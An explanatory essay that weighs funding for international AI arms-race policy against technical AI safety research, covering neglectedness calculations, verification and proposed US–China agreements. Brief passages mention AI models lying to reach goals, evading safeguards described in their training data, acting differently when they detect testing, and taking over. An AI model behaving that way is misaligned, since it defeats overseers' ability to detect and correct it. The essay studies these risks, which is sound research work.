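# Is policy work on the AI arms race neglected compared with technical AI safety research?

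## What is being compared, and what "neglected" means

Donors who want to lower the risks of advanced AI can fund technical AI safety research, the scientific and engineering work of making AI systems do what their developers intend and detecting when they do not. They can also fund arms-race policy, which aims to prevent, slow or make safer a competition between states over advanced AI. Early advice to donors put technical research first. Some people now think that ranking is out of date, because policy work on the race has so little money and so few people that the next dollar would do more there. Others still agree with the old ranking, and a few worry that more work on "the race" would make it worse.

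Most of this argument has taken place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a donation or career does the most good. The argument also uses the movement's vocabulary, in which "neglected" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech.

### The two kinds of work

A technical safety researcher might study interpretability, which means examining a model's internal computations to find out how it arrives at its outputs. Another might put a model in a situation where lying would help it achieve a goal, to see whether it lies.

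One typical arms-race policy project is verification, which means working out how one country could check that another is keeping an agreement, for instance that it is not training a forbidden model in a hidden data centre. Another is a Track 2 dialogue, in which experts from rival states talk unofficially about things their governments cannot yet discuss. Verification is largely an engineering problem, so a count that sorts people by their degrees would class those working on it as technical researchers, even though the purpose of their work makes it arms-race policy.

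AI governance is a much wider field than either example suggests. It includes research, advice and advocacy on the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), an early research agenda, distinguishes technical safety work on how AI is built from governance work on the institutions and contexts around it. Its topics include unemployment, inequality, surveillance, market concentration and public opinion. About five of its fifty-odd pages cover race dynamics and ways of avoiding or ending a race.

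Many claims draw conclusions about arms-race policy from evidence about AI governance as a whole. AI governance now employs plenty of people, but most of them may work on domestic regulation, so their number doesn't show that arms-race policy is no longer neglected. Similarly, a law that makes companies publish their safety tests is a real success for governance, but it is weak evidence that policy work can restrain a great power. Courts and police enforce domestic law, but nothing comparable enforces agreements between rival states.

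### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, each state builds up its weapons because the others are building up theirs, and this can start without anyone wanting a war. Suppose one state develops a weapon purely to protect itself. Its rival can see the weapon but not the motive, and since a wrong guess could be fatal, the rival builds one too. The first state takes this as proof of hostile intent and builds faster. Both have spent more and neither is safer. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Verification matters so much in arms control because a state that can check what its rival is doing has less need to assume the worst.

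Dafoe defines a technology race by the large gains from being ahead. These gains give every competitor a reason to give up some caution for speed. With advanced AI, that means spending less time testing and fixing a system before deployment, so even the winner may end up with a system it cannot control.

In a podcast interview from Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said that if one government thinks another regards AI as strategic, it has to plan for the risks the other might take, whatever its own view of the technology. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Dafoe described it as an apparently off-the-cuff comment to Russian students at a televised event about their science projects, but media around the world seized on it. He also thought "arms race" was hyperbole for the rivalry between companies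 such as Google and Facebook, which is commercial rather than military.

### The three-factor framework

The standard tool for comparing causes is the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, made it quantitative in late 2014. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours popularised that version, calling the first two factors "scale" and "solvability".

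What a donor wants to know is how much good one extra dollar does. Nobody can observe that directly, so Cotton-Barratt split it into three ratios:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiply them and "% of the problem solved" cancels, then "% increase in resources" cancels, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

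Suppose, to use invented numbers, that solving 1% of a problem is worth 10,000 units of good, and that a 1% rise in resources solves 0.1% of the problem. If the field spends $10 million a year, one more dollar raises its resources by 0.00001% and does 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.01 units of good. If the field spent $100 million a year and nothing else changed, one more dollar would do a tenth as much good.

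That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changed. If S is the share of the problem solved and R is resources, one more dollar adds dS/dR. The framework rewrites this as (R × dS/dR) × (1/R), where the first bracket is tractability and the second is neglectedness. The Rs cancel whatever the facts are, so the formula alone cannot show that neglected fields are better bets. That also requires diminishing returns.

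If progress follows the logarithm of spending, S = k ln R, then dS/dR = k/R. The first bracket is k at every size of field, so only crowdedness affects what an extra dollar achieves, and it achieves more in the less crowded field. With constant returns, S = cR, the first bracket is cR, which grows exactly as fast as 1/R shrinks. An extra dollar then adds c to progress however much has already been spent, so neglect is irrelevant. With increasing returns, an extra dollar achieves more in the larger field.

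80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, expects returns to diminish in most cases, probably logarithmically, because people take the best opportunities first, but it says returns might increase at very small scales. Arms-race policy could be such a case, because a verification scheme that covers only half of a rival's data centres may reassure nobody, so the first few million dollars may achieve little until the rest of the money arrives. For problems with constant or increasing returns, the EA Forum entry cites a variant by William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder that replaces neglectedness with "leverage", the effect that existing work has on the value of additional work.

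Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, but it may matter less than the other two. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay models research on a problem of unknown difficulty. In this model, an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is everything spent so far. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the dollar is worth kB/z. Scale is B, neglectedness is 1/z, and tractability is k. The value of k is p/ln(y/z), where p is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y.

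Because of the logarithm, large differences in difficulty make much smaller differences to tractability. With an even chance of success, k is about 0.11 if success needs a hundred times the spending to date, and about 0.036 if it needs a million times. The second problem needs ten thousand times as much spending as the first but is only about three times less tractable. For a first estimate, Cotton-Barratt used annual spending in place of the running total and tried the method on nuclear fusion. With research spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time resources have increased a hundredfold, it gives about $22 of benefit per dollar.

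Cotton-Barratt himself notes an exception to the argument. If a problem may be impossible to solve, p falls sharply, and so does tractability. Sceptics of arms-race policy tend to have this exception in mind. They usually claim that no plausible amount of charitable money will influence Washington or Beijing. That is a claim about p, so the logarithmic part of the argument doesn't address it. The model also suits science better than diplomacy, because it assumes that a solution, once found, keeps producing benefits, whereas a treaty can lapse.

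### Neglected by whom, and compared with what

In a talk on how to choose causes, Cotton-Barratt (2016) preferred the word "uncrowdedness". He objected that people sometimes use "neglected" to mean that a field deserves more resources, when in the formula it means only that few people are working in it.

A field can be neglected in absolute terms, with very little spent on it given what is at stake, or relative to some alternative. Technical safety research and arms-race policy could both be badly neglected in the absolute sense. That would be a good reason to move money from elsewhere to either of them, but not a reason to choose one over the other. The dispute is about relative neglect, and the gap has to be large to matter much. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, two points represent a factor of ten, so a field half as crowded as the other gains about 0.6 of a point. Misjudging the importance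 of either problem by one row of the scoring table changes its score by two points.

Cotton-Barratt also separated two senses of "priority": how much the world should spend on a problem in total, and how much good the next dollar does given what the world already spends. A person can consistently believe that humanity should devote far more to avoiding an AI race than to technical research, and still send this year's donation to a technical lab.

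Neglectedness also depends on whose spending counts. Philanthropists may ignore a problem that governments or companies fund heavily. AI companies have commercial reasons to fund some technical safety work, since customers want systems that follow instructions, and foreign ministries already employ diplomats and arms-control specialists. A tally of foundation grants misses both. Governments also spend on AI in order to win the race, but that money should not count as spending on arms-race policy. When 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness, it usually counts only deliberate effort on a problem, then lowers the solvability score if most of the useful work happens as a by-product of something else. This method is reasonable as long as the solvability adjustment is actually made.

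Low spending is also a reason to enter a field only if others stay away for bad reasons. Dafoe thought they did, because the harms of advanced AI fall across borders and generations, so no single government or firm has enough incentive to prevent them. A sceptic can reply that donors sensibly decided they could not influence great-power diplomacy, which would produce the same spending figures.

How each field is defined can bias the comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and "arms-race policy" is narrower than "technical AI safety". *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a forum post on misuse of the framework (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation), describes a related mistake, in which the estimator uses a broad problem to judge importance and a narrow one to count the people working on it. An estimate would make this mistake if it credited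 arms-race policy with the whole value of peace between the United States and China but counted only the staff of a few AI think tanks. The post also expresses doubt that any amount of investment in technical alignment research, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, could bring the risk from rogue AI to about zero. So an estimate that credits technical work with removing the entire danger is inflated too.

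### Where the question came from

Brian Tomasik made this comparison early, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, last updated February 2016). He thought there was a decent chance that governments would be the first to build artificial general intelligence, because no powerful military would leave it in private hands for long. He argued that hostility between those governments would make them more willing to skimp on safety and to use AI as a weapon, so averting an arms race seemed to him an important research topic. The measures he listed ranged from direct ones, such as better verification and better-enforced nonproliferation treaties, to indirect ones, such as trade, democracy and weaker nationalism. He also worried about publicising the idea of a race at all.

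Tomasik did not expect to find cheap opportunities in promoting world peace, because it already had plenty of supporters, though nuclear nonproliferation looked "relatively underfunded even compared with anti-poverty charities". He still suspected that "more direct MIRI-type research has higher expected value". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe. He considered international cooperation a good option for donors who did not want to fund MIRI. He gave this ranking in a few sentences with no calculation, and "suspect" is his own word, so the essay is better evidence of what a thoughtful person in that community assumed at the time than of which option was better.

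Readers immediately questioned him about feasibility. On the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, one commenter objected that surveillance would have to catch secret projects that might need only "a few programmers in a few rooms". Another reply conceded that limits on AI would be much harder to verify than those on nuclear weapons. The objection about secret projects assumes that advanced AI needs very little hardware, which seemed more plausible then.

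By 2018 the technical field had grown. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris about a conference in Puerto Rico where a doctoral student and his supervisor ran into each other, neither having known that the other cared about AI safety. By the time of a conference in Asilomar two years later, the field had research agendas and leading labs were working on safety. Several people there remarked that AI strategy, an early name for governance work, was about where safety had been at the time of Puerto Rico. Dafoe thought governance lagged because AI researchers had seen the problem before social scientists did. His own centre at Oxford, one of the first to specialise in governance, had almost a dozen people. If returns diminish, growth in technical research lowers the value of another dollar spent on it, so a ranking from 2013 may no longer hold.

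Dafoe also disputed the ranking on grounds of importance. He wrote that building the right institutions is plausibly close to "a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks, and that without them it may take a "technical miracle" to get through safely. If he is right, technical research matters less than governance, because a lab under pressure to win may not use the safety methods it has. Defenders of technical work answer that no institution can require a method nobody has invented. Dafoe, who ran a governance centre, offered his claim as a judgment and gave no estimate to support it. He advised researchers to work where their skills and interests gave them an edge, and did not tell them to switch fields.

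His agenda lists six conditions that make international cooperation on AI more likely, and he thought AI compared badly with other domains on four of them: agreement on what a deal should contain, ease of verification, low risk from being cheated, and weak incentives to cheat. He thought these disadvantages might be offset if the parties came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their own existence.

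## The case that arms-race policy deserves the next dollar

People who would give the next dollar to policy work mostly accept that the obstacles Dafoe listed are large. But they point out that AI companies already know many ways to make their systems safer and do not use them. They blame competition, and expect new safety methods to go unused too until a law or agreement binds every competitor. They think an extra person or dollar achieves more in policy work than in research, because very few people are working toward such a law or agreement.

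The fullest recent version of this argument is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk. He discloses this conflict of interest in the post and tells readers to discount his claims accordingly. He also warns that he published quickly and expects some of his claims not to hold up. He revised two of his numbers after readers commented.

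### Safety practices that companies know and do not use

Segerie cites ratings by SaferAI, which scores how well AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that copied every best practice in the industry would have scored 59%, so companies could have improved considerably without new research. The other 41 points would require practices no company had adopted, and the scores don't show whether those practices still need to be invented. The ratings date from 2024, according to Segerie's FAQ, so they may be out of date.

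Segerie gives other examples. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for parts of dangerous pathogens. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions such screening, but Segerie says no country requires it. Anthropic has more than once accidentally trained on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading that reasoning, which works only if training hasn't taught the model to make it look good. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who used to think solving misalignment would take fundamental insights. Shlegeris now thinks about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to adopt.

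One reader doubted that current best practices are good enough. Another vaguely recalled Shlegeris clarifying that his list was for AI at around human level, not for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at everything. Segerie agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but replies that the known measures address present and near-future systems. He adds that people would find out whether these measures are enough by using them, because incident reports and outside tests produce the evidence. This is a decent answer for the next few years, but aligning a superintelligence still depends on research that nobody has done.

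He offers much less support for the claim that competition is the reason, saying only that companies don't seem to adopt these measures under current competitive pressure. Anthropic's training mistakes look more like carelessness than a decision to cut corners, though a company in a hurry is probably more careless. A race between AI labs also can't explain why governments haven't required DNA screening, since the firms that would have to do it are DNA sellers, not AI labs. The cause affects what a donor should fund. Telling officials about the danger helps if they don't know about it, but if states are competing, even an official who is completely convinced may refuse to slow down alone.

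### What political will might buy

Segerie uses "political will" to mean how far a few influential people have moved through four stages. A policymaker first learns that serious people see a big problem, then comes to believe it, then pushes for safety, and finally keeps pushing even when that requires some sacrifice. Segerie has in mind about 100 people who set the direction of policy and perhaps 1,000 around them, such as advisers, staffers and leading journalists. He estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI.

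Congress is a little further along. By mid-2026 about 40 of its members, or 7%, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control over AI, and the number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. Segerie counts about three who push for safety even when it is to their disadvantage. At that growth rate, more than half of Congress would be discussing the subject within about 15 months. Some of that increase would happen without new grants, which slightly weakens his case. He answers that public discussion is only an early step, and that political will is unlikely to grow fast enough on its own.

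He takes his estimate of what more political will would achieve from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Greenblatt described a range of futures that differ in how hard the world tries to make AI safe. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement, with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt tentatively estimated that the risk of AI systems taking over is about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A, a relative reduction of about 84%.

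In a comment on Segerie's post, Greenblatt wrote that he now expects a significantly smaller reduction, and that much depends on how well governments carry out the plan and how robust and focused the political will is. Segerie then added the newer figures, about 45% for Plan D and 19% for Plan A, a relative reduction of about 58%.

These are one forecaster's judgments, and no data could confirm them yet. They also compare two scenarios, while a donor needs to know the effect of one grant. If a grant raised the chance of Plan A by one percentage point, and the world would otherwise get Plan D, it would lower takeover risk by 0.26 percentage points on the newer figures. Technical research would do as much good if the same money cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to about 44.7%. Greenblatt's numbers don't show which result would cost less to achieve.

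Technical research should also get credit for part of the difference in risk between the two plans. As Segerie says, political will lowers the risk partly by giving researchers time to finish and apply their work. Without that work, an agreement would be worth less. But he points out that each step from Plan D towards Plan A should bring some of the benefit.

### Plans that depend on China

Greenblatt and five others also wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan depends on the two countries reaching an agreement by 2029.

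Under the plan, countries would make a verified deal to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, according to the summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. The countries would spend the extra decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. They would also agree to be very open about AI research, which, as Lawfare's interview with Kokotajlo explains, is meant to stop each side from racing against what it imagines the other is doing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin".

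This is useful evidence for someone who favours policy work. Several of the people who wrote the plan think hard about technical safety, and the best plan they could come up with needs a diplomatic agreement before the technical part can succeed. Segerie complains that they treat political will as fixed, when advocates could increase it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement made the related point that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the safety community's view of AI by 2028. If leaders don't adopt that view on their own, somebody has to persuade them.

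MIRI, whose mathematical research Tomasik once ranked above work on international cooperation, has turned its whole strategy towards communications, as Segerie notes. A team there has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would come into force in stages and postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which the team thinks could take decades. The team admits that such an agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, cede the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian control, but it thinks racing is worse. An organisation that believes in technical research might stop putting it first for the same reason. If the research needs decades and a race would allow only a few years, the research can't finish in time unless somebody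 arranges a delay.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. Their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman's main objection is that both governments may fear the same disaster and still find no terms that suit them, a problem that better verification doesn't solve. China might sign in exchange for access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept the United States well ahead as containment.

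Plan A also requires a lot of verification. According to Friedman, it would have countries declare about 99% of the world's AI computing power and refit it for monitoring. It would also place Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia to make them vulnerable. The project's own assessment found that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, and that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

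Friedman thinks Plan A is politically unrealistic, but he would still spend money on other arms-race policy. He calls verification research a sensible investment and would start with narrower steps, including crisis hotlines, advance notifications and limited inspections of declared civilian sites.

### Why the field is small, and whether that helps

By one estimate, American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Segerie thinks this is partly because research brings more status: researchers publish papers that colleagues can admire, while a successful meeting with an adviser leaves nothing to cite. Funders also treat a second group with the same message as redundant. A 2022 post had argued for moving people from technical research to "buying time", but the LessWrong community concluded that outreach backfires when people do it badly, and that people would do it badly.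 Segerie thinks that conclusion was probably reasonable given the evidence at the time.

He also thinks advocates censor themselves. CeSIA removed the page about risks on its website, which he now considers a mistake. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, named no specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation. They worried that officials who disagreed about a risk would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign the joint submission and sent its own.

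Segerie's team searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance to show how rarely anyone raises the subject. Only one contained the word "takeover". A commenter then had an AI model read every submission and found that 108 of them, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie reviewed the 64 that his own tool had tagged for AI pursuing its own goals, and only about nine discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. The first search missed many organisations that were worried but used other words, so his point still holds, but in a weaker form.

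His account of persuasion complicates the argument from neglect. He cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so he expects a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff to do almost nothing. In his view, officials change their minds when several independent people tell them the same thing. If that's right, the first few meetings with an official achieve little and later ones achieve more. Returns would then increase at small scale, and neglect would no longer be a reason to expect much from an extra dollar.

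Segerie also says that easy opportunities are everywhere, and that CeSIA was, to his knowledge, the first organisation to present on loss of control at three major international institutions. Getting a first meeting with officials may be easy even if convincing them takes many more. A donor who believes him should probably fund enough work to reach the same officials repeatedly, or join other donors who will, because a small isolated grant might pay for only the first, nearly useless meetings.

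A bigger problem with the 3.6 figure is that it compares advocates with *governance* researchers, who work out what policy should be, and leaves out technical researchers. Someone could accept all of Segerie's complaints about policy papers that nobody reads and conclude only that think tanks should write less and lobby more. To justify moving money out of technical research, he needs a separate comparison with that research.

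Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, points out that AI companies and philanthropists both put a lot into technical safety research, while the companies' spending on policy mostly opposes safety regulation. But he says he made no serious attempt to estimate the amounts. He also says he was in a poor position to judge which kinds of technical research might be underfunded, and that he has no background in policy.

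Dickens thinks neither approach is likely to prevent extinction, but he is more hopeful about policy, partly because researchers are clearly nowhere near solving alignment, whereas it is less clear what it would take to get good regulation. Cotton-Barratt's model weakens this reason, because in it being very far from a solution lowers the value of an extra dollar only modestly. But the model has no deadline, and Dickens's argument depends on one. He thinks transformative AI may be so close that work needing 10 to 20 years to mature will come too late. He also thinks people with longer forecasts should agree that the field spends too little on work that could produce results soon.

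His evidence that policy can succeed comes from American domestic politics. The public supports regulation, and SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. Segerie adds two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and credits each to one legislator who cared a lot.

Jason Green-Lowe, whose estimate gave the 3.6 figure, makes a similar argument about time. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, and wrote a series of posts urging the field to move resources into advocacy. He says it is a mistake to wait for better policies or better advocates, because developers may pass a point of no return first. He thinks some common-sense rules would clearly do more good than harm. These would essentially require a developer to check with someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or an employee with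 whistleblower protection, before deploying a billion-dollar model.

Segerie doesn't know why the Center for AI Policy failed to get funding. Its strategy looked sound to him, but he says funders may have had good reasons to turn it down. If they did, its lack of money isn't evidence that donors overlooked a cost-effective opportunity.

Segerie has another reason to expect policy work to become relatively more valuable. He expects AI to speed up research, including safety research, far more than it speeds up agreement among people. If he is right, some technical work that donors fund today will soon be much cheaper, while persuading a minister will take about as long as it does now. This argument assumes that AI systems can be trusted to do safety research, which people in the field disagree about.

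### How many people in the field agree

Some evidence on their opinions comes from a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, and 58 answered a question asking them to choose up to three sub-fields that it was most important to give significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and China-US relations led the list. Only 15%, or about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14.

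The result is striking because many of the respondents have spent years on AI safety, and the question was about added resources, which is what a donor wants to know. But respondents could pick only three options, so someone who would put technical research fourth gave the same answer as someone who would give it nothing.

Critics on the EA Forum objected to the sample. One said that the organisers had chosen people partly because they shared a set of ideas, told them to read memos by prominent members of the same group, and then surveyed them. He guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another listed groups with different views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought that about half of those groups were decently represented.

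The organiser who replied accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, and that some people had read the memos before answering the survey. But attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and he thought many people had probably answered before reading them, though he didn't have full data. Better sampling might not have increased support for technical research. More people from MIRI and the pause campaign would presumably have raised the vote for policy, while more academics and Anthropic staff might have lowered it.

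The critics objected to the wording of a different question, which asked whether "the community" should direct more or fewer resources to each type of risk. Some people may have answered as if the total could grow, and others as if more for one risk meant less for another. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI taking over (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2), though those who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Support for more spending was highest for the risk of people using AI to seize power, at +0.78. These answers don't show opposition to technical research, since policy work can also address misaligned AI.

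In their memos, the attendees broadly agreed that the field is short of talented people, not money. If so, a donor's next dollar may do little for either arms-race policy or technical safety research unless it helps to find or train someone.

### Advocacy in general, or the race in particular

Most of Segerie's evidence is about getting governments to regulate companies. A parliament can require incident reports or DNA screening without a rival state's permission. A national law can also bind all the companies racing each other within a country. His best example of success is also domestic. One person at the campaign group ControlAI brought together a cross-party group of Canadian MPs, who signed a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

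The case for arms-race policy also assumes that states won't regulate properly while they fear falling behind other states. Segerie mentions this fear briefly, saying that governments feel pressure to accelerate and that the Draghi report on Europe's competitiveness has turned them against regulation. If the fear is strong, persuading governments one at a time won't be enough, and an international agreement becomes necessary. If it's weak, lobbying for national laws is probably cheaper and more likely to work.

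Dickens raises this question but doesn't pursue it. He notes the objection that American rules might let Chinese developers take the lead, calls it a good reason to prefer global cooperation, and says he can't answer it briefly. He would like to see work on how to enforce a worldwide moratorium, but the two projects he recommends most highly for reducing extinction risk are talking to policymakers and drafting legislation. Green-Lowe's proposals are domestic as well.

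The support for international work comes from Greenblatt's estimates, Plan A, MIRI's treaty and the summit attendees who chose China-US relations. This evidence is more speculative than the evidence for advocacy in general, but the potential benefits are larger. The large reduction in risk that Greenblatt estimates depends on a strong international agreement, so it doesn't apply to a campaign for national reporting rules.

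Even people who want an agreement disagree about what to fund first. Segerie thinks basic verification methods are already good enough to begin with, and that what's missing is political will. If Friedman's reading of the Plan A assessment is right, much of what a large agreement would need is missing too. Segerie's view of crises gives some support to preparing it in advance. He accepts that Mythos, an Anthropic model that made officials worry about AI-enabled hacking, may have done more for political awareness of cyber risks than every civil-society group combined. But many of the officials he met suspected hype, and few went on to worry about loss of control. He concludes that a crisis changes policy only if advocates have prepared people to understand it. Inspection and monitoring also have to be prepared before a crisis, because nobody can train inspectors or develop equipment in the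 few weeks when leaders are frightened enough to sign an agreement.

Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends taking the present level of political interest as given and looking for proposals that also serve officials' existing goals. Its example is AI-assisted vaccine development, which could protect people against engineered pathogens while appealing to governments that want growth. This approach makes sense for policy in general but is harder to apply to an arms race, because a government that wants growth and military advantage may see a limit on its own AI as a threat to both.

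In a 2025 comment on *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, Segerie called a treaty against developing superintelligence the only reasonable option. He was more flexible in his 2026 post, saying that the exact demand may matter less than having advocates agree on one, such as a set of red lines or an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. A donor who funds this kind of advocacy is paying to make officials worry about catastrophic risk, and those officials may respond with a national law, a treaty, or a faster national AI programme.

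## The case that technical research is still the better use of the next dollar

Supporters of technical research can agree that political will is scarce but doubt that governments would know what to do with it. They can also argue that research, unlike an unsigned treaty, may help even if diplomacy fails.

### What governments would agree to

If the United States and China agreed to deploy only safe AI systems, officials would have to decide which systems count as safe, and researchers can't yet tell them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates this problem from checking compliance. An inspector might confirm that a developer used less than a set amount of computing to train a model, or that the model scored below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities. Somebody would still have to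 work out whether a model within those limits is safe.

Caleb Watney, who took charge of American AI policy at the funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026, has the same worry. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he writes that it is "surprisingly hard to know what technical red lines" governments should enforce today. Two or three years earlier, he recalls, safety researchers generally wanted developers to include alignment research in a model's training data so that the model would understand what people wanted from it. The emerging view is that developers should leave this research out, because a model can learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. A treaty written in 2023 might have required a practice that many researchers now consider harmful.

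But an agreement can stop countries from training more powerful models without defining safety. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh suggests developing equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Governments could enforce that rule without knowing how to align models, and researchers would have more time to learn how.

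That time is worth something only if researchers use it. In the simplest model, progress on safety equals the amount of research done each year multiplied by the number of years available, so adding 1% to either adds 1% to progress. If dangerous AI is five years away, 1% of the remaining time is about 18 days, and a policy grant that won an 18-day delay would do as much good as a research grant that enlarged the whole technical field by 1%. The model is crude. Some experiments take a long time however many people work on them, so it understates the value of delay. But although an agreement's value depends on research, a donor choosing which to fund also needs to know whether research or time costs less to increase.

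### Methods that cross borders

A Chinese laboratory could adopt a published safety method without the government agreement that a treaty requires. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that make language models less prone to faults such as deception. The agents worked partly on Qwen and GLM, two model families from Chinese companies, and reduced the faults. Anthropic, the company behind the study, then released the software so that other developers could use it on their own models.

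But the laboratory could also ignore these methods, as companies already ignore many safety measures they know about. Even if it did use them, Washington might have no way to tell. Baker and colleagues point out that one country's caution may put it at a disadvantage while barely reducing the danger, because an uncontrolled system built elsewhere could still cause global damage. So sharing a method can make a willing rival safer, but it does little to reassure a government that fears its rival is reckless unless that government can verify what its rival is doing.

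### The price of caution

If companies in a race skip safety measures because they cost money, delay a product or make it worse, research that reduces these drawbacks should lead companies to adopt more safety measures, even if no law or treaty requires them to. This matters a great deal if governments don't intervene. Marsh thinks futures with little government involvement are the most likely and an agreement between China and the United States is the least likely.

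Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that safety can get cheaper. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best attempt, which used about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. By comparison, Tülu 3's developers used roughly 300,000 preference pairs (two answers, with a label for the better one) to align their model, and Llama 2-Chat's developers used over 1.4 million.

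Anthropic goes further in its summary and calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. But the agent had to improve only ten kinds of behaviour, on the same audit that measured its success, while production training has to cover much more. Chen and colleagues warn against applying the result to alignment as a whole. They also rejected methods with bad side effects, such as making the model refuse harmless requests more often. So they found some safety measures that place little burden on a developer, but they did not make a burdensome measure easier. A company with a rival close behind could still save months by skipping careful testing.

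A more basic objection is that developers may respond to cheaper safety by taking bigger risks elsewhere, as some formal models of races predict. If those added risks are large enough, the race would be no less dangerous.

### Tools that treaties need

Defenders of technical work also argue that policy can't achieve much without engineers. A government can't enforce limits on dangerous models or on training unless somebody knows how to test models for danger and detect training.

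*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) calls this kind of work "technical AI governance", meaning technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Such work can show where governments need to act, help them choose between policies, or make a policy enforceable. For example, better ways to test a model without seeing its internal workings would let outside auditors check more of what a company claims. The paper sorts the open problems by what a regulator wants to do, such as get access to a system or verify a claim about it, and by what the regulator examines, which could be data, computing hardware, models or products in use.

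They classify all this as part of AI governance rather than AI safety because its purpose isn't to directly improve the safety of AI systems. By that definition, engineers who build equipment for checking a treaty are working on arms-race policy, so the need for such equipment is a weaker reason to fund technical *safety* research. A donor who accepts that treaties need better tools should pay for those tools, and interpretability research may contribute very little to them.

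Some work serves both technical safety and policy. Developers can use a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon to learn what to fix, and the same test could set a threshold in an agreement. Laboratories and inspectors could also both use methods for checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

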